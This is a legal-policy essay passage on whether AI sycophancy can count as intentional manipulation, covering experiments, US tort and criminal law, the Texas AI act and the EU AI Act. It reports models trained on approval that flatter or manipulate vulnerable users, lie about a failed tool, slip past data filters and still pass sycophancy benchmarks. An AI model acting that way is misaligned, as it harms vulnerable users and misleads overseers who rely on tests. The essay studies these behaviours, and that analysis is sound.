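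An invented example shows why training favours a model that is encouraging only with gameable users. Suppose a frank answer gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while an encouraging answer gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that is always frank gets a thumbs-up 78.8% of the time, and one that is always encouraging gets it 11.6% of the time. A model that is frank with ordinary users and encouraging with gameable ones gets it 80.2% of the time. The gain is small, but training rewards it, and the harm falls only on the people most vulnerable to it.

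Such a model can also pass ordinary tests. On two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues and a benchmark of toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before that training. A company could run public sycophancy tests, get a good result and still release a model that manipulates a few of its users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety-training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, though the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about the failed tool and instead talked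 people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was probably harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its users were simulated. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they call the set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. They didn't test real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. Training on longer conversations was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour further. The experiment shows that a reward for approval can produce targeted manipulation without anyone asking for it, but a court can't use it to judge how often this happens in commercial products. The researchers answer that only a small minority of real users need to rate answers as the simulated users did, which seems plausible. A developer that relies on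 paid raters runs less risk of targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answers.

### The developer's aim, knowledge and recklessness

Krook lists several places to look for a chatbot's intention: its designers, the product or service, the user, and the foreseeable effects. A hypothetical case helps to compare them. A company sells a fasting app built on another company's model. The developer trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, and the app company's system prompt tells it to be "the user's biggest fan". On the sixth day of a fast, a man with diabetes writes that he feels dizzy but badly wants to reach day seven. The assistant praises his willpower and tells him to keep going. He continues the fast and ends up in intensive care.

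The developer chose to reward approval, so it wanted the man to like the answer. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn for their criminal law, someone acts purposely if a result is their conscious object, knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow, and recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. On these facts, the developer did not act with the purpose of harming the man or prolonging his fast.

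It is harder to decide whether a developer's knowledge amounts to intent. With hundreds of millions of users, a developer can be almost certain that its model will flatter somebody into a dangerous decision. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point to a rule in American tort law that treats people as intending a result if they act knowing it is substantially certain. But a carmaker also knows that some buyers will die in its cars, and we don't say it intends those deaths. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, has advised limiting the rule to harm to a particular victim, or to a small class of potential victims in one area. A developer's statistical knowledge about millions of strangers would therefore seldom count as intent.

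Recklessness fits better than purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument by the philosopher Marcia Baron that manipulators needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. A developer that rewards approval without caring how the model obtains it comes close to this, and since OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o update, large developers can't easily claim ignorance of the risk. A developer that tested its model and filtered its data could reply that it had not disregarded the risk, even if these precautions failed, as they did in the booking experiment. Recklessness is also a lesser degree of fault than purpose, so proving it may not satisfy a law that requires an intentional aim.

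It is also hard to say what a company knows. One team may know that a reward favours flattery, another that people with diabetes use the product, and a third may approve the release without hearing from either. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. Another federal appeals court rejected that method in a 2010 fraud case. Even where courts allow it, combining employees' knowledge doesn't show that the company intended harm if each team's aim was harmless.

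The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed reading a company's intentions from the systems it adopts and operates, without searching for one guilty employee. This approach suits sycophancy quite well, since a reward for thumbs-up clicks is a system that the company designed and could change. But every system has by-products, so a court would need a way to distinguish results the system exists to produce from those the company merely tolerates. The best evidence would probably be what the company did when it learned about the flattery, and whether it kept the reward because users came back more often.

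### The business that writes the instructions

The app company put its wishes in writing, so its aim is the easiest to prove. But a short instruction can lead a model to use methods that the instruction doesn't mention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess its name. It came up with this method itself. Similarly, an app company that asks for unconditional enthusiasm may get a kind of pressure that it never described.

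Ayres and Balkin argue that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If the app company had employed a human coach and told her to cheer everyone on, and she had cheered on a dizzy man with diabetes, the company could hardly claim that her advice was unrelated to its instructions. The same should hold when the coach is a model.

The app company can fairly argue that "biggest fan" is an ordinary way to ask for a friendly tone. It could expect a reputable model to put a user's safety first, and it had no access to the training data or the reward. This defence is strong after the first incident but much weaker after twenty complaints. It is also stronger if the prompt only set the tone. An instruction such as "never tell a user to stop a fast" would show that the company aimed to influence the decision that put the man in hospital, though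 not that it wanted him to be hurt.

Many businesses use a model with almost no instructions of their own. If the model flatters their customers anyway, an accuser will find very little intent on the businesses' part and will have to look for it in the developer or the model.

### Whether the model itself can intend anything

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if, when it performs a behaviour, we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They want to distinguish systematic manipulation from manipulation that happens by chance. They aren't claiming that the system has a mind or moral status, and they stress that its designers remain responsible for making it safe.

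Ward and colleagues turn a similar idea into a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance would make some other action just as good for the agent. Someone waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so their growth is what she intends. In simplified form, the agent intends an outcome if

expected reward of what it did ≤ expected reward of an alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

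A further condition excludes side effects, by allowing only the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good.

Suppose the assistant is rewarded when the man approves of its reply, which happens 90% of the time if it praises his fasting and 50% of the time if it frankly warns him. If the warning were guaranteed to win approval as often as the praise, it would also score 0.9, so the assistant intends to win his approval. If he were instead guaranteed to keep fasting whatever the assistant said, the warning would still score only 0.5 and praise would remain better, so his decision to continue is an unintended side effect.

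That result depends on how the company collects its ratings. If the app asks for a rating only when somebody completes a fast, the assistant can be rewarded only if the man keeps going, so his decision to continue becomes a means to approval. Under this definition, an assistant that praised him for that reason would intend the decision too. Similarly, in one part of the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. An investigator should therefore find out when a company asks for ratings as well as how much weight it gives them.

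The definition is narrower than many legal ones. If someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it, the passengers' deaths are a side effect under this definition, but criminal courts often treat a virtually certain side effect as intended. The broader legal approach wouldn't change much in the fasting case, because the man's collapse was far from certain.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4 by changing the prompt. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. An investigator could test flattery the same way, by telling the assistant that the user has already given a thumbs-up and can't change it, then checking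 whether the answer becomes franker.

This test is difficult to interpret because changing a prompt may change more than one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to what the text was about, or made it put safety ahead of helpfulness. A sentence about ratings could similarly alert an assistant that somebody is testing it.

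A negative result would also be awkward for a law meant to protect users, because sycophancy could look less intentional the more ingrained it is. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they later put the coin right in front of the agent, it ran past the coin to the end, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. An assistant that flatters people even when it has no approval to gain may likewise have learned flattery as a habit.

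Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a prosecutor might look there for evidence of intent. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained model a private scratchpad, its reasoning frequently showed a willingness to manipulate users, nearly always with the justification that this was for the user's own good. Only rarely did it include a plainly harmful motive. Earlier research has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. It may be useful evidence that a model noticed a risk, but it is much weaker evidence of why the model ignored that risk.

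Even if a model can intend something, no court can fine it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose separating the legal status of an AI system from attribution, and list factors for deciding when the law should regard AI conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. They apply this approach to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. The law could then take the assistant's conduct into account without making the assistant a legal person. But somebody would still have to pay, and holding a company liable for an "intention" that none of its staff shared, however careful they were, is strict liability under another name. That may be good policy, but a legislature should adopt it openly.

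### If nobody intended it

The most natural description of the fasting case may be that nobody intended the man to carry on. Ayres and Balkin similarly say that today's AI doesn't have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that laws based on intent would therefore give companies immunity whenever they use AI. They propose presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and holding the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care.

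Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about threats must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, partly because people who fear a mistake by the courts may keep quiet. An AI program has no such fear, but the company behind it does, and may make its assistant so cautious that users lose honest encouragement. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights don't ordinarily call for a different standard from speakers' rights, which answers the legal argument better than the practical concern about overcautious assistants.

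A more serious obstacle is that judges can't simply replace "intentionally" with "unreasonably" in a statute. Ayres and Balkin's approach is a good guide for legislatures, and courts can already use it in negligence cases like those against OpenAI. But it doesn't extend a law that requires intent to a company that had none.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk redefines manipulation as aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. The influence doesn't have to be hidden. A father can manipulate his daughter by openly making her feel guilty until she cancels a holiday. Sycophancy fits the second half of the definition very well, since a flattering assistant would praise the man's sixth day of fasting whether or not he had any good reason to continue.

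Carelessness doesn't remove the problem of intent, because the first half still requires an aim, but it makes that aim much easier to find. An accuser wouldn't have to show that anybody wanted to mislead the man, only that somebody wanted him to feel pleased and didn't care whether the method gave him reasons. A developer that rewards thumbs-up clicks may well fit that description. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a later post on the subject, goes further and focuses on "non-accidental" influence, which can include influence by generative AI.

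Klenk's carelessness is also different from legal negligence. A con artist who plans every word is careless in Klenk's sense, because he doesn't care about his victim's reasons. The word "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, which is perhaps why Klenk now prefers "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

The definition covers much harmless behaviour, such as parents distracting a toddler from a tantrum. Klenk accepts this and thinks manipulation is often permissible. A legislature that adopted the definition would therefore also need to require harm, or it would ban a large part of ordinary family behaviour and most advertising.

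### Texas's requirement of an intentional aim

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025), the act's sponsor had earlier abandoned a bill modelled on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which fellow Republicans considered too restrictive.

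The section on manipulation forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" physically harm themselves, including by suicide, harm someone else, or engage in crime (Texas Legislature, 2025).

The word "encourage" in Texas's AI law describes sycophancy well. Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot did little more than encourage him when he wondered whether he could kill the Queen. The obstacle to applying the law is the phrase "intentionally aims". Texas's Penal Code defines intention as a conscious objective or desire, and a court could easily borrow that definition even though the AI law isn't part of the code. A developer that rewards approval consciously aims to satisfy users. Knowing that its model sometimes endorsed violent plans would not give it the required aim.

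The list of harms excludes most of the other cases. The woman who lost her savings on a camera shop didn't hurt herself physically, and neither she nor the retired teacher with the dull novel committed a crime. The man with diabetes damaged his body by fasting, so his lawyers might call that physical self-harm, but they would still have to identify someone who intended it.

The law could apply to a business that built a chatbot to goad people into violence, or that told an assistant to support every user's plan to attack someone. If the second business said it only wanted loyal customers, a court could reject that excuse because the business had explicitly told the assistant to encourage violence. There is no such instruction when sycophancy emerges from training.

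The version of the bill that the Texas Legislature first received might have reached further. It also included a clause, absent from the enacted law, providing that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices". This wording attributed the intent to the system, so courts would have had to decide whether software can intend anything, perhaps with a test like the one from Ward and colleagues.

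The state's attorney general enforces the Act, as AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) notes. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, observe that the Act allows punishment for only a few intentional harms but expands the state's powers to investigate. For sycophancy, those powers may matter more than the ban. An investigation could reveal how a company weighted its users' clicks, and plaintiffs or regulators elsewhere could use that information under laws that don't require intent.

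Lawmakers have faced the same choice in finance, where trading algorithms can distort prices. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Intent can affect the outcome even where the law doesn't require it, as in most consumer law. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who found that American courts still treat proof of intent as key evidence in deception cases.

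### How the EU ban lost one kind of intent and gained another

The manipulation ban in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour. Those words implied a purpose, and a recital referred to the intention to distort behaviour. Under the final text, adopted in 2024, it is enough that a technique has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

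But during the negotiations the European Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban. The legislature stopped requiring that the result be intended, but put the word "purposefully" in front of the technique. These changes are compatible, because a company could deliberately use guilt to keep subscribers and unintentionally cause one of them to stop taking medication. On that reading, "effect" covers the unplanned result, but somebody must still have chosen to use guilt.

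Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, link "purposefully" to intent and use it to distinguish deliberate from incidental manipulation. They were writing before the final text, and they take the definition from Carroll and colleagues, so the intent can belong to the system. *Beyond Accuracy* is stricter and reads the word as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose. Supporters of an intent requirement can also cite recital 29 of the final Act. It does not require anyone to have intended significant harm, but it still refers to an intention to distort behaviour, which it says outside factors may rule out.

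The European Commission doesn't require human intention, because the system itself may deploy the technique. Its Guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on how models learn to manipulate, but the Commission doesn't adopt their definition of intent and considers only what a technique objectively aims to do.

The difference would matter most for an assistant that flatters out of habit. If "purposefully" requires planning by the system, a regulator would need evidence of that planning from altered prompts or written reasoning, and habitual flattery might not qualify. If an objective aim is enough, the regulator could rely on the pattern of answers, for example by showing that the assistant's advice on fasting changes to match what each user hopes to hear. The Commission's approach is much easier to apply, and it suits a technology whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

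The scholars have the better argument from the text, and because the fines are severe, a court may hesitate to apply "purposefully" to something nobody intended. A regulator can avoid the dispute if the assistant's answers were deceptive.

Fault may also matter when a regulator sets the fine. Under Article 99 of the Act, one factor to consider is whether the breach was intentional or negligent. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about similar wording in the EU's data protection law, the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It added that the regulator needn't identify a responsible employee or show that management knew about the breach. If the Court applied this reasoning to the AI Act, the developer in the fasting case could escape a fine by proving that it had been careful, though good intentions alone would not be enough.

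### How the duty divides between provider and deployer

The European Commission's Guidelines divide responsibility between providers and deployers according to what each controls, so a regulator does not have to hold only one of them responsible. A provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and it should build in safeguards that it can show are effective. It is also expected to forbid prohibited uses in its contracts and give deployers proper instructions. A deployer must not use the system in a prohibited way or bypass the provider's safeguards.

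The fasting app company may be both a provider and a deployer. A business is a provider if it has an AI system developed and sells it under its own name, and a deployer if it uses a system under its own authority in the course of business. The employee who typed "biggest fan" into the prompt is neither, because she was acting for the company. The developer might argue that the ban applies to AI systems and that it supplied only a model. That argument is weaker if the developer offered a ready-made assistant for others to build into their products. The Commission applies the ban to general-purpose systems supplied for integration, and it counts access through a programming interface as putting a system on the market.

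If the flattery came mainly from training, the developer is best placed to prevent it, because only the developer can change the reward, and it can test the model across many subjects before anyone builds on it. The app company can still test how the assistant answers people who feel unwell during a fast, which the developer may not have thought to do. Ayres and Balkin suggest a similar division for AI that defames people, with separate duties for the companies that train a model, adapt it and offer it to the public.

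If the flattery came mainly from the prompt, the app company bears more of the responsibility. It bears still more if the model's original safeguards would have made it advise the man to stop and the company wrote its prompt to get around them. For a deployer, the Commission counts even unforeseeable misuse as use of the system, so the app company couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody expected a fasting coach to be used that way.

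The developer's terms of service would give it only limited protection. The Commission accepts that, for some of the Act's other bans, such as the one on inferring employees' emotions at work, a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and contractual limits because the provider can't know where a customer will use the system. The Commission doesn't extend that allowance to manipulation. A developer that measured its model's flattery, did nothing to reduce it and merely told customers not to manipulate anyone would not have done enough.

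Both companies' duties continue after release. The Commission expects ongoing monitoring and updates, though it doesn't want providers to watch everything their customers do. In its example about emotion recognition, a provider should act once it learns of a prohibited use, whether from a report or from its own checks. By the same reasoning, if the app company received complaints about dangerous encouragement and passed them on, the developer would have to examine its model and the app company its prompt, without either waiting for the other to admit that it intended the flattery.
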